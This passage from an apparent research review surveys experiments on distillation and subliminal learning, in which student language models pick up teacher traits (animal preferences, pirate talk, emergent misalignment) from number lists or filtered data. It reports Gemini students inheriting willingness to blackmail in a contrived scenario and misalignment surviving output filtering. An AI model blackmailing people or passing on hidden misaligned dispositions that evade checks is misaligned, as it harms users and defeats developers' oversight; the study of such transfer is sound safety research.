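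In WildChat, 72.3% of the relevant examples were neutral, while in Alpaca 67% were supportive. The students' answers shifted in the same directions. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. WildChat also made the Qwen model more neutral than Alpaca did. Bhatia and colleagues did not calculate how much of the variation followed the base model, so their result can't be compared directly with the silhouette scores.

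The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they measured different things. WildChat contains many neutral answers to political questions, so a student trained on it can learn to give them. It is much less likely to contain paired questions that demonstrate anchoring. Similarly, songbirds picked up the syllables of a recorded song more readily than its tempo.

Two other papers give evidence that post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, shapes behaviour. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed models through training and found that their final pattern of giving way to pressure became predictable only in post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-training made models behave less like people, across model families and sizes. This result is in tension with the 2023 finding that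 instruction tuning strengthens human-like biases, and suggests that results for a few biases don't extend to behaviour in general.

A team at Google DeepMind has compared teachers more directly. The team's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that pretrained Gemini models given only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) scored much like the finished products on safety tests. The team therefore looked for the origin of several unwanted traits in the example answers. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training the Gemini 3 Flash base model on answers to the same 10,000 requests while varying which model wrote the answers.

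Two traits depended on the teacher: date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026, and willingness to blackmail in a contrived scenario. Both persisted when a larger Gemini model had written the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo 3's training mixture, which two other models had written. Students of the remaining teachers also tended to score higher when their teacher did.

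Negative emotion, measured by repeatedly telling the model it was wrong, hardly depended on the teacher. It was lower in Olmo 3 than in the Gemini base model trained on the same kind of data, which points to a difference between the base models. The comparison is inexact because Gemini received only a sample of Olmo's data. The team also did not train the Olmo base model on Gemini's answers. Without that fourth group, one cannot tell whether Olmo would have acquired date confusion from the same teacher, or measure the interaction between teacher and base model.

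### One teacher and six students

DeepSeek carried out half of a large cross-fostering experiment when it trained six smaller models, four Qwen and two Llama, on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) puts the number of training examples at about 800,000. Because all six students had the same teacher, differences between them must come from something else, such as their base models or sizes.

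Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, gave the students risky questions in Chinese. The responsibility rate is their measure of how often a model handles such a question responsibly and offers positive guidance. They compared each student with a version of Qwen or Llama that its own developer had trained to follow instructions:

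| Base family and size | Developer's own version | R1 student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 62.2% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 63.7% | 50.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 63.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.7% | 50.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 50.3% | 53.8% |

Scores for the developers' own versions span 19 percentage points, and the students' scores span fewer than 7. Qwen's developer versions averaged 12 points higher than Llama's, but the Llama students averaged 2 points higher than the Qwen students. Training on one teacher's data seems to have largely erased the difference between the families. All six students were also worse than the developers' versions at recognising discriminatory content, by between 2 and 25 points.

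*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that two of the students, Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, were made from versions without the developers' instruction training. For at least these two, Zhang and colleagues are not comparing the same model before and after distillation, although they present the comparison that way. Those students may never have had the habits that distillation appears to have removed. Zhang and colleagues also had no matched control, so long training on any teacher's reasoning might have had the same effect.

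*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial control by including students of the same sizes made with a different distillation method. It measures models' robustness to small wording changes designed to mislead them, which is more a skill than a disposition. R1's data sharply reduced robustness in both Llama 8B and Qwen 14B, in the worse case from 56.9 to 2.6 out of 100. The other method reduced it moderately in Llama and improved it in Qwen, so its effect depended on the base model.

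The researchers also compared each student's internal activations with those of its base model on 50 misleading prompts, on a scale where 1 means the activations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. R1's Llama and Qwen students scored 0.09 and 0.07, compared with 0.83 and 0.53 for those trained by the other method. R1's data evidently changed both models greatly, which may be why so little of the difference between the families remained on the Chinese safety test. The cross-tuning experiment used adapters and less data, and may have left more of the base model's influence intact.

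Even so, the students did not take on all of R1's behaviour. *R1dacted* (2025) describes 10,030 questions on subjects sensitive in China that R1 censors, either by refusing to answer or by reciting a stock reply. The six students censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of them, with little difference between Qwen and Llama. But when the researchers trained a Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan, it censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. The most likely explanation for the six students' low rates is that DeepSeek's training data contained very few examples of censorship.

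## Experiments with training data that look unrelated to the trait

A student trained on neutral answers to political questions can become neutral by imitating them. Lists of numbers contain no opinion to imitate, so Cloud and colleagues' claim that a student can acquire a love of cats from them needs stronger evidence. Several teams have repeated the experiment on models with publicly available weights. Most found the effect, which was sometimes very large, but the teams disagree about the conditions it requires.

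### The size of the effect

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, report one of the clearest replications. They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats and had it write 10,000 lists of numbers. They checked the format of the lists and had Claude Haiku 4.5 flag any with a conceivable link to cats, such as the number 9 (for nine lives) or the character codes for c, a and t. The student, a rank-8 adapter, still named cats in 67.7% of its answers on average over six seeds, compared with 2.0% before training. The 95% interval runs from 49.0% to 86.4%, so results can vary widely between runs.

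Much of this scatter probably comes from the numbers that the teacher happens to generate. Nief and colleagues generated six datasets for each animal, and the strength of the effect varied much more between datasets than between students trained on the same dataset with different seeds. Ten students trained on one dataset are therefore not ten independent tests of a teacher, just as ten pups from one litter are not independent tests of their mother.

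Training on numbers can make a student less likely than the original model to name its teacher's favorite animal. Nief and colleagues tested students whose teacher favored cats. The original model named cats in 9.5% of its answers, but students with large adapters did so in less than 2%.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) compared each student with a matched control instead of with the untrained model. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights and was not trained to follow instructions. They measured the probability it gave to the name of the teacher's animal after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the", rather than asking it questions. They trained nearly 6,000 students that came from the same Pythia model as their teacher, and 97% of these gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did. The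 median gain over the matched control among those students was 35 percentage points. For OLMo models with a billion weights, the figures were 86% and 10 percentage points.

The effect was also specific to the teacher's favourite animal, rather than a general increase in mentions of animals. For four animals tested in Pythia models, the average probability of the favourite rose by 0.29 to 0.47, while the combined probability of nine other animals fell by 0.01 to 0.02.

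Training for longer often strengthened the preference in Pythia but damaged the model's general language ability. The controls showed similar damage without acquiring the preference, so the damage does not explain the effect. However, some of the largest effects occurred in students too damaged for any developer to want to use.

### Dependence on the system prompt

A student can show a strong preference under one system prompt and none under another. Qwen2.5 has a default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher with this prompt, with a version naming ChatGPT and OpenAI instead, or with an empty one. They then tested each student under all three. With rank-32 adapters, the students named wolves in these percentages of their answers:

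| | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Qwen prompt | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| Trained with ChatGPT prompt | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Trained with empty prompt | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

In each column, the student whose training prompt matched the test prompt has the highest figure. The first student named wolves 12.9% of the time when tested with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% for the original model. This difference is probably not a weak remnant of the preference, because the student trained with the ChatGPT prompt scored almost the same. The test prompt alone seems to change how often the model names wolves, so comparing students within a column is safer than comparing every figure with 8.9%.

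Matching prompts do not guarantee the effect. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt for both training and testing, students of cat-loving and owl-loving teachers acquired no preference at any rank. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the default prompt raised the best result for wolves from 50.4% to 75.8% but almost eliminated the preference for cats.

The wording seems to matter more than its position. Some students trained with the default Qwen prompt named owls more often when the researchers moved the prompt's sentences to the start of the user's message (57.9% at best, against 21.4%). Nobody has a good explanation for why one wording works for wolves and another for cats.

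A developer who tests a student under only one prompt could therefore miss a trait that appears under another. For the same reason, negative results are hard to interpret, including some in the disputes that follow.

### Adapter rank and the amount of data

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls subliminal learning an artefact of low-rank adapters. Their main evidence is that the effect first grows and then shrinks as the adapter's rank increases. With the default prompt for both training and testing, students named the teacher's animal in these percentages of their answers:

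| | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |

The best rank differs from animal to animal. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found the effect at rank 8 only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. At higher ranks it also appeared for several other animals, including eagles, but it didn't appear for dolphins at any rank. The exact peaks are uncertain, because another of the paper's comparisons puts the peaks for eagles and wolves at rank 64.

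Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also found none when they fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, and concluded that subliminal learning depends on low-rank training.

In *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank*, Feng (2026) challenged this by varying the learning rate and the amount of data. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. Nief and colleagues used the same rate, 0.0002, at every rank. They also set the adapter's scaling number α equal to its rank r, so the factor α/r in the adapter formula was always 1. With that choice, smaller adapters need a higher learning rate to learn equally well, so using a single rate puts them at a disadvantage.

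Feng first reproduced the rise and fall with 10,000 lists and a learning rate of 0.0002. He then chose the best learning rate for each rank, excluding students that could no longer write coherent English. Low-rank students now acquired the preference for cats, so the effect no longer rose with rank. It still fell at higher ranks, and no learning rate produced any effect at rank 256 or under full fine-tuning.

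More data made up most of the remaining difference. With 250,000 lists, students acquired preferences for owls and dogs at every adapter rank, and full fine-tuning came close to the adapters as the number of lists grew to a million. Repeating the same lists helped much less. Forty passes through 10,000 lists (400,000 examples counting repeats) had less effect than two passes through 25,800 lists (51,600 examples), so high-rank students evidently need more variety and not just more training.

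So the effect is not an artefact of adapters, although Nief and colleagues were right that it disappears under full fine-tuning with their settings. Blank and colleagues' own results also show the effect without adapters. In a further experiment, they used 100,000 lists and made the teachers by adding a steering vector to the model's internal activations. Some fully fine-tuned students acquired traits such as talking like a pirate, though less strongly than students with adapters.

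The need for more data offers limited protection. DeepSeek trained R1's students on about 800,000 examples, which is within the range Feng tested, although passing on a trait may take more or fewer reasoning examples than lists of numbers.

The advantage of low ranks may also be limited to number lists. Feng trained another model on pairs of ordinary answers, one marked as better than the other. He selected the pairs for which a teacher's preference for the better answer increased most when it was told to love owls. Students with higher-rank adapters then mentioned owls more often in their stories than those with lower-rank adapters. He has no explanation for the reversal, and the two experiments used different models and animals.

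Some reports of no effect may also result from how researchers measure the trait. In one of Feng's full fine-tuning runs, the probability of "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the student almost never answered "cat" for the first thousand steps, and then the preference seemed to appear suddenly. The usual sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, so a trait can grow for some time before it shows up in any answer.

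### Plain gradient descent and adaptive optimisers

The second dispute is about the optimiser, the rule that turns the errors a model makes in training into changes to its weights. If g is the gradient for a weight w (how fast the error grows as the weight increases) and η is the learning rate, then plain gradient descent makes the change

w ← w − ηg

Adam, the most common adaptive optimiser, makes the change

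w ← w − ηm/√v

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v a running average of their squares (leaving out small corrections). A weight whose gradients are small but consistent barely moves under plain gradient descent. Under Adam, it moves about as far as a weight with large gradients.

Blank and colleagues obtained the effect with Adam but not with plain gradient descent. The result held when they adjusted the learning rates so that both methods predicted the training data about equally well. But Nief and colleagues, using the same Qwen model, found that plain gradient descent transferred the preference about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues mention a positive result of this kind but say they could not reproduce it.

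Tang and colleagues have the strongest counterexample. They trained Pythia students on 10,000 lists from dog-loving and lion-loving teachers, and obtained the effect with plain gradient descent and full fine-tuning together. This needed a much higher learning rate than Adam did. The four teams' settings differ in several ways:

| | Student models | Number lists | Full fine-tuning | Plain gradient descent |
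|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000, three passes | No effect | Effect |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B | 10,000, two passes | No effect | No effect |
| Feng | Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 to 1 million | Effect with enough data | Not tested |
| Tang and colleagues | Pythia 160M | 10,000, twenty passes | Effect | Effect |

One clear success without an adapter or an adaptive optimiser shows that neither is necessary. It is less clear how far this result applies to larger models. Pythia-160M is almost fifty times smaller than the Qwen model, its teachers learned their preference through fine-tuning rather than from a prompt, and its students went through the data twenty times. Adapters and adaptive optimisers probably make the effect much easier to obtain in larger models, and many developers already use both.

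### Conflicting results for Llama 3.1

Nief and colleagues found almost no subliminal learning of a preference for cats, eagles or wolves in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But when Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained the same model on numbers from teachers prompted to love a particular animal, the students named that animal almost 100% of the time.

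Both teams used adapters, but Hadley and Gultepe trained on 30,000 lists for each animal, three times as many as Nief and colleagues. They also searched for the best training settings for each combination of model and type of teacher, whereas Nief and colleagues list only one value for each setting except the rank. The teams haven't changed these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

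Other teams' results suggest that the negative result is the exception. Blank and colleagues obtained the effect in Llama 3.1 for some of the 16 animals they tried. Their adapters matched some of Nief and colleagues' in rank but used a scaling factor α/r of 4 instead of 1, which strengthens the adapter's influence on the model. Blank and colleagues also transferred a preference for tigers to Llama 3.1 by having the teacher paraphrase ordinary text.

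*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found an effect in Llama 3.1 with settings close to those of Nief and colleagues: 10,000 examples, three passes and the same learning rate. But it measured changes in the probability of each answer, which can reveal shifts too small to show up in sampled answers. Most likely, Llama 3.1 is susceptible, but the preference shows up in sampled answers only with suitable settings.

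Researchers still have trouble predicting when the effect will occur. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* describes it as very brittle and argues there is no reliable way to tell in advance which traits a given training process will pass on. That may be slightly too pessimistic. Blank and colleagues measured how easily they could push the original Qwen model towards each animal by altering its activations, and this predicted fairly well which preferences its students would acquire (a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals). Students had not acquired the predicted preference for peacocks after two passes through the data, but they had after ten. Tang and colleagues found that in Pythia, the strength of the teacher's own preference predicted transfer about as well and was easier to measure.

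### Transfer to related traits

Students sometimes acquire a preference close to the teacher's but not identical to it. Nief and colleagues noticed that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* studied this systematically with 30 colours, 30 animals and 30 cities. For each teacher's trait z and each possible answer z′, it calculated

gain(z, z′) = average of log [probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before training]

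where the average is over ten questions, such as "What's your favorite color?" Students of a teacher that favoured emerald sometimes showed a larger gain for green than for emerald itself.

The study covered 30 combinations of model, type of training data and type of trait. The data included two-digit numbers, chemical symbols, solutions to maths problems and Python code. Each combination had 30 teachers, which made 900 tests in total. In 678 of them, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own.

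The teacher's own trait came first in only 222 of the 900 tests, but that is about seven times as often as it would have if the teacher had no influence on the ranking. Each trait was ranked against 29 other traits, so chance alone would put it first in about 30 tests.

The evidence that related traits gain together is stronger. The researchers sorted each set of traits into six groups, such as families of colours or regions of the world. In all 30 combinations, traits from the teacher's group gained more on average than traits from other groups, even excluding the teacher's own trait. This would rarely happen if the groups were unrelated to what the students acquired.

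Tang and colleagues, however, found hardly any change in animals other than the teacher's favourite. The measure may explain part of the difference. An answer whose probability rises from 0.1% to 1% has a gain of log 10, or 2.3, while one that rises from 10% to 40% has a gain of only log 4, or 1.4, although far more of the student's answers change. A related trait can therefore have a large gain and still appear rarely. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* also ranked answers by their final probability and found that competitors still often ranked higher, so the measure is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models and the way the teachers acquired their traits also differed.

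A test for the teacher's exact trait can therefore miss a change in a related one. For example, if the teacher tends to flatter, the student might acquire a general eagerness to please without the particular habit that researchers look for.

### What a favourite animal can tell us

Blank and colleagues offer some evidence that a student that names owls has acquired the preference and not only the concept. They remark that a student that has acquired a preference for cats never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, which it presumably would if the word had simply become more likely everywhere.

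Yet Feng's student models also mentioned the teacher's animal when he asked for a short story or for advice on everyday subjects such as budgeting, even though these prompts didn't ask for a preference. In Tang and colleagues' Pythia models, the animal's probability rose by only 0.018 on prompts such as sums and questions about capital cities, a small fraction of the increase on questions about favourites. Students seem to acquire something broader than a stock answer to one question, but it may be a mixture of a preference and a readily available concept.

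Broader traits can pass through numbers too. Blank and colleagues prompted teachers to behave as pirates or to love haiku, then trained students on number lists the teachers wrote. The haiku student answered questions about rivers, gardens or peace in short three-line verses, while the original model wrote ordinary prose. The pirate student introduced itself as Captain Jack. These traits affect how a model answers almost any question, so they are closer than a favourite animal to the dispositions that concern safety researchers. They are also easy to see, unlike a disposition to deceive.

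In most of these experiments, the teacher's trait comes from a system prompt. Unwanted traits in a real teacher would more often be part of its weights, which may make the effect weaker. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to prefer cats, its students named cats in only 19.2% of their answers after nine passes through the data.

### Misalignment

Misalignment here means a tendency to give harmful, untruthful or unhelpful answers. If misalignment can pass through data that looks harmless, removing bad examples will not be enough to keep a student safe. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud and colleagues found that students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then tested the idea in several ways.

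Each teacher was a model fine-tuned on bad answers of one narrow kind, such as harmful medical advice. This fine-tuning is enough to make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. The student began as a copy of the original, well-behaved model. The teacher answered a range of harmless requests, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, filtered out any answers that still seemed harmful or incoherent.

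The researchers compared three methods of training. Two were hard-label and soft-label distillation. In the third, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own text and the teacher only reports how probable it finds each token the student chose. If s(y) and t(y) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to that token, training reduces the average of

log s(y) − log t(y)

so the student becomes less likely to write tokens that the teacher finds improbable. It never trains on anything that the teacher has written.

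In the experiments with Llama 3.1 students, the original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers averaged 83.3%.

| | Hard labels | Soft labels | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmless requests | 57.6 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Maths problems | 25.6 | 31.8 | 24.5 |

The figures for varied requests are striking but harder to interpret, because these requests asked for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, the same kinds of task on which the teachers had learned to misbehave. Slightly bad advice could have passed the filter, and a student could have learned to misbehave from its content.

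Solutions to maths problems leave much less room for bad advice, so they make a better test of whether unrelated data can carry the trait. Training on them had a much smaller effect, even with more than six times as many examples in each round, but it still roughly quadrupled the rate of misaligned answers.

Askin and colleagues also replaced the teacher's solutions with the reference solutions supplied with the maths problems. The teacher contributed only its probabilities for each next token, yet the students still gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. In another test, they let the students write their own text and removed any misaligned output before training them on it. The students became just as misaligned as they did without the filter. Checking the text therefore cannot reliably keep the trait out if the students train on the teacher's probabilities.

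The 6.7% rate was measured before any training, so it does not show what distillation from a well-behaved teacher on the same maths problems would have done. It probably would not have caused a large increase, because when already misaligned students learned from a well-behaved teacher, all three methods brought misalignment close to its original level.

Soft labels also allow an experiment rather like cross-fostering, because one model can write the answers while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B and two misaligned models, one trained on bad medical tutoring and the other on bad sports summaries. The table gives the students' average percentage of misaligned answers:

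| | Answers written by medical model | Answers written by sports model |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities from medical model | 52.8 | 51.7 |
| Probabilities from sports model | 12.8 | 16.4 |

Changing the model that supplied the probabilities shifted results by about 38 points on average, while changing the writer shifted them by about 1. The students' pattern of misbehaviour across subjects and tasks also followed the source of the probabilities. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines what kind of misalignment the student acquires, and the data control how much. This fits their results for soft labels, but in hard-label distillation the student receives only the text, so nobody can separate the two influences in this way.

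Students of misaligned teachers generally remained less misaligned than their teachers, whereas well-behaved teachers restored misaligned students almost completely. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training makes good behaviour easier to restore than to remove. They filtered only the misaligned teachers' answers, which makes the comparison slightly uneven, but on-policy distillation showed the same asymmetry with no filtering in either direction.

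The animal experiments are good evidence that unrelated-looking data can change a model's behaviour, but the size of the effect for cats or wolves is a poor guide to its size for traits that matter more. Developers do not normally train a model to resist liking owls, so an animal preference may be easier to instil than a harmful disposition. However, a few thousand examples of bad advice are enough to make a model misbehave on many subjects, so misalignment may be unusually easy to trigger.

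## Experiments that vary what teacher and student have in common

Teachers and students in the number experiments usually came from the same base model, and Cloud and colleagues had reason to think that this shared origin was essential. They argued mathematically that, under certain conditions, training on a teacher's outputs moves a student toward the teacher if both started from the same initialisation. They also tried to pass traits between models with independent initialisations, but failed. If a shared origin were essential, developers could keep a teacher's hidden traits out of a student by choosing a teacher from another model family.

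Tang and colleagues mention a few earlier exceptions, in which Schrodi and colleagues found modest transfer through number lists between some different models. But these models, like OLMo and T5 in the cross-tuning experiment, differ in too many ways at once to show which shared property matters.

### Taking the base model apart

Tang and colleagues varied initialisation and data order separately in versions of Pythia-160M that had all trained on the same text. Some versions shared the original's initialisation but received the text in a different order, while others differed from the original in both.

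Tang and colleagues also needed versions with the same data order and different initialisations. Three public models were described this way, but their saved weights show that the description was wrong. Each began with its own random values, but by the first training step the original Pythia's initial values had replaced them. The researchers confirmed this by examining rows of the vocabulary table that belong to tokens that never occur in the training text. Training shrinks these rows without changing their direction, and in the finished models they still pointed in the same directions as the original's initial rows. The researchers therefore pretrained two new models with different initialisations.

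They also retrained the original model with the same initialisation, data order and version of the training software. Preferences passed between this copy and the original only about as well as between models that share an initialisation but not a data order. The copy trained on 8 processors instead of 32, and tiny rounding differences probably accumulated over its 143,000 training steps. Sharing a base model therefore means more than sharing the same starting weights and the same text in the same order.

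### Initialisation and data order in Pythia

Each teacher was a version of Pythia fine-tuned to prefer dogs, cats, lions or pigs, and each student trained on 10,000 number lists from its teacher. For every pair of base models and every animal, the researchers also trained control students on numbers from the teacher's base model. They then counted how many students of the fine-tuned teacher gave the animal a higher probability than any of these controls did. Gains in the table are in percentage points over each student's matched control.

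| What teacher and student shared | Students | Share beating every control | Median gain among those | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 6,000 | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Initialisation but not data order | 12,120 | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Data order but not initialisation | 6,000 | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Neither | 26,879 | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |

All four shares are well above chance. When the researchers reassigned the control label at random, only one share in twenty exceeded a threshold of 2% to 4%, depending on the row. A student can therefore acquire a preference from a teacher even when the two share neither initialisation nor data order.

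Each median gain covers only the students that beat every control, so it is not an average effect across all students. In the last row, 81% of the students are left out. Including them would almost certainly lower the median below 0.8 points, possibly to near zero. The shares, by contrast, may understate transfer, because a student could acquire a little of the preference without beating the highest control. They also depend on which training settings the researchers tried, so 19% is not the chance of transfer for a developer who trains one student with sensible settings.

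Among pairs that shared neither property, the median gain of successful students was 5.6 points for dogs and 0.4 for pigs, so the pooled median of 0.8 describes neither animal well. The table's raw shares for pairs with and without a common data order, 16% and 19%, are also not a fair comparison, because the two rows contain different mixtures of animals and training settings. For dogs alone, the share was 28% with a common data order and 14% without one.

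Tang and colleagues made fairer comparisons by averaging over all students, successful or not, within the same training settings. For dogs, students with the teacher's own base model gained 38 points more than those that shared only its initialisation. Those students in turn gained about 7 points more than students that shared neither the initialisation nor the data order. Sharing only the data order made no detectable difference to the average.

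Sharing an initialisation clearly matters in Pythia, but it accounts for a small part of the advantage of having the same base model. Adding a shared data order cannot explain most of that advantage either, because the retrained copy had the same initialisation and data order and still behaved like a model with a different data order. Having the same weights in teacher and student at the end of pretraining seems to matter most.

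The size of the gap also depends on when training stops. In Pythia, when teacher and student shared a base model, average transfer peaked after 3 to 10 passes through the data and then fell. For one base model, it had fallen to 11% of its peak by the twentieth pass. Average transfer between different base models was still rising at that point. The strongest transfer between different base models often came after this long training, which damages the student, so gains as large as 61 points are unlikely in a usable student. Weaker transfer was detectable much earlier.

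### Pretraining text, size and architecture

The researchers repeated the experiment with OLMo models of a billion weights, pretrained on three collections of web and other text called Dolma, DCLM and C4. The trait was a preference for elephants.

| What teacher and student shared | Students | Share beating every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 1,050 | 86% | 9.6 |
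| Initialisation but not text collection | 2,100 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Text collection but not initialisation | 1,050 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 2,100 | 37% | 2.5 |

Here transfer was slightly higher with a shared text collection than with a shared initialisation, but the evidence for a difference is weak. The 48% comes from only three pairs of base models, and average transfer did not differ significantly among the three kinds of mismatched pair. The results show only that sharing an initialisation had no detectable benefit in OLMo.

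This result and the Pythia result come from different tests, so they do not necessarily conflict. All the Pythia versions had trained on the same text, so even the pairs that shared "neither" had that text in common. The OLMo models that shared an initialisation started from the same weights but then trained on different text, which could well make two models differ more than reordering the same text does. Perhaps a common start helps only if later training does not erase the resemblance. Nobody has yet tested this directly, and the models also differ in size and architecture.

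The OLMo figures are in one way a better guide to practice, because training on the numbers barely affected these models' language ability. Successful students in mismatched pairs typically gained 2 to 3 percentage points from a starting probability of about 3%. This roughly doubled the probability, but few users would notice the change.

Preferences also passed between models that could not share an initialisation. Pythia-410M has a different number of layers from Pythia-160M, yet 18% of students beat every control when one taught the other. The share was 14% between Pythia-160M and the OLMo models, which also differ in architecture. The median gains among successful students were 1.9 and 2.5 points, respectively.

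### Training on the teacher's probabilities

With soft labels, it hardly mattered how closely teacher and student were related. Tang and colleagues gave the teacher its preference for an animal by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented documents that mentioned the animal's popularity in passing. The documents imitated encyclopedia entries, medical abstracts and forum posts. The student then wrote continuations of ordinary text, and training moved its probabilities for every possible next token towards the teacher's. Control students learned from a placebo teacher, fine-tuned on similar documents that contained no animals.

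The researchers ignored any continuation that mentioned an animal. In a sample of these runs, this removed about a quarter of the students' continuations but only 4% of the controls', because the students mentioned the animal more often as they acquired the preference.

For bears and lions, the researchers tested all 100 combinations of ten Pythia base models as teacher and student. Every student gave the animal a higher probability than its control did, and students that shared the teacher's base model had no consistent advantage.

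This is probably because the teacher's probabilities are much more closely related to the trait than a list of numbers is. At each position they include a probability for the word "bear", even if the word doesn't appear in the text. A student needs the same vocabulary as the teacher to use this information, but not similar weights. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, the transfer from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M almost disappeared once the researchers removed animal names from the comparison. The soft-label results are therefore strong evidence that a foreign teacher can pass on a preference, but weaker evidence that it can do so through unrelated information.

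The effect also appeared in larger models and other model families. The researchers tried 30 combinations of different base models. Most of these models were Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, and the rest were an OLMo model from the chip company AMD and two small Qwen models. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the students gained at least 2 points on average. The other four all paired a large Pythia teacher with a Pythia-160M student.

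In 13 of the 30 combinations, students acquired more of the preference from a teacher with a different base model than from one with their own. For two Pythia students, the difference was about 30 points when the other teacher was the AMD model. Stronger preferences in the teachers with a different base model don't explain all 13 cases, because in 5 of them that teacher had the weaker preference. A developer who trains a student on a teacher's probabilities therefore cannot count on a different base model to prevent the transfer of preferences.

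### Good teachers and good students

Swapping which of two base models is the teacher and which is the student can change the result considerably. Pythia-160M passed its preference for bears to every larger Pythia model up to 2.8 billion weights about as well as to a copy of itself, but as a student it acquired little of the preference from any of them. The difference in size does not fully explain this. Pythia-410M is about two and a half times as large as Pythia-160M, and Pythia-1B is larger than Pythia-410M by about the same factor, but only the smaller pair showed a clear imbalance.

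The same thing happens with number lists. The OLMo model pretrained on C4 was a comparatively good teacher for the models pretrained on Dolma and DCLM, while the Dolma model was a good student and a poor teacher. In Pythia, the imbalances were largest for dogs and much smaller for cats, lions and pigs, so a model's quality as a teacher is probably not fixed.

A cross-fostering study would handle this by estimating an effect of the teacher and an effect of the student. Tang and colleagues did something similar with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during pretraining. They took 13 checkpoints from the second half of a model's pretraining, used each as a teacher and as a student, and measured transfer in all 169 combinations. In their simplest model,

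transfer from t to s ≈ a(t) × b(s)

where a(t) is how effective checkpoint t is as a teacher and b(s) is how responsive checkpoint s is as a student.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early checkpoint has a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and a late one has a = 0.9 and b = 0.8. The early checkpoint would then raise the late one's preference by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, while the late one would raise the early one's by only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the early checkpoint taught a copy of itself, the gain would be 0.06. Someone who ran only that last test might conclude that the early checkpoint was a harmless teacher, when the gain was small because the copy responded weakly as a student.

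This simple product explained 85% to 97% of the variation in 13 such grids, covering ten versions of Pythia and four animals. The researchers then added a term for closeness:

transfer from t to s ≈ a(t) × b(s) + c × exp(−|t − s|/L)

The extra term is largest when teacher and student come from the same point in pretraining, and it shrinks as those points get further apart. The parameter c sets its size, and L sets how slowly it shrinks. With this term, the model explained about 95% to 98% of the variation, and 90% to 97% in combinations the researchers had left out of the fitting. A model that only added the two effects did much worse. The model with the extra term also worked well in three of four OLMo pretraining runs, but less well in the fourth, where it explained about 70% of the variation in the left-out combinations.

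The young finches in Mets and Brainard's tempo experiment learned best from a song that suited them, and no family was much better at learning overall. The checkpoints show nearly the opposite pattern. Some teach almost every student better, some learn better from almost every teacher, and accounting for how closely teacher and student match explains only another 1 to 10 percentage points of the variation. But all the checkpoints in a grid come from one pretraining run, so they are already closely related. The large advantage of sharing a base model shows that matching matters far more between separate runs.

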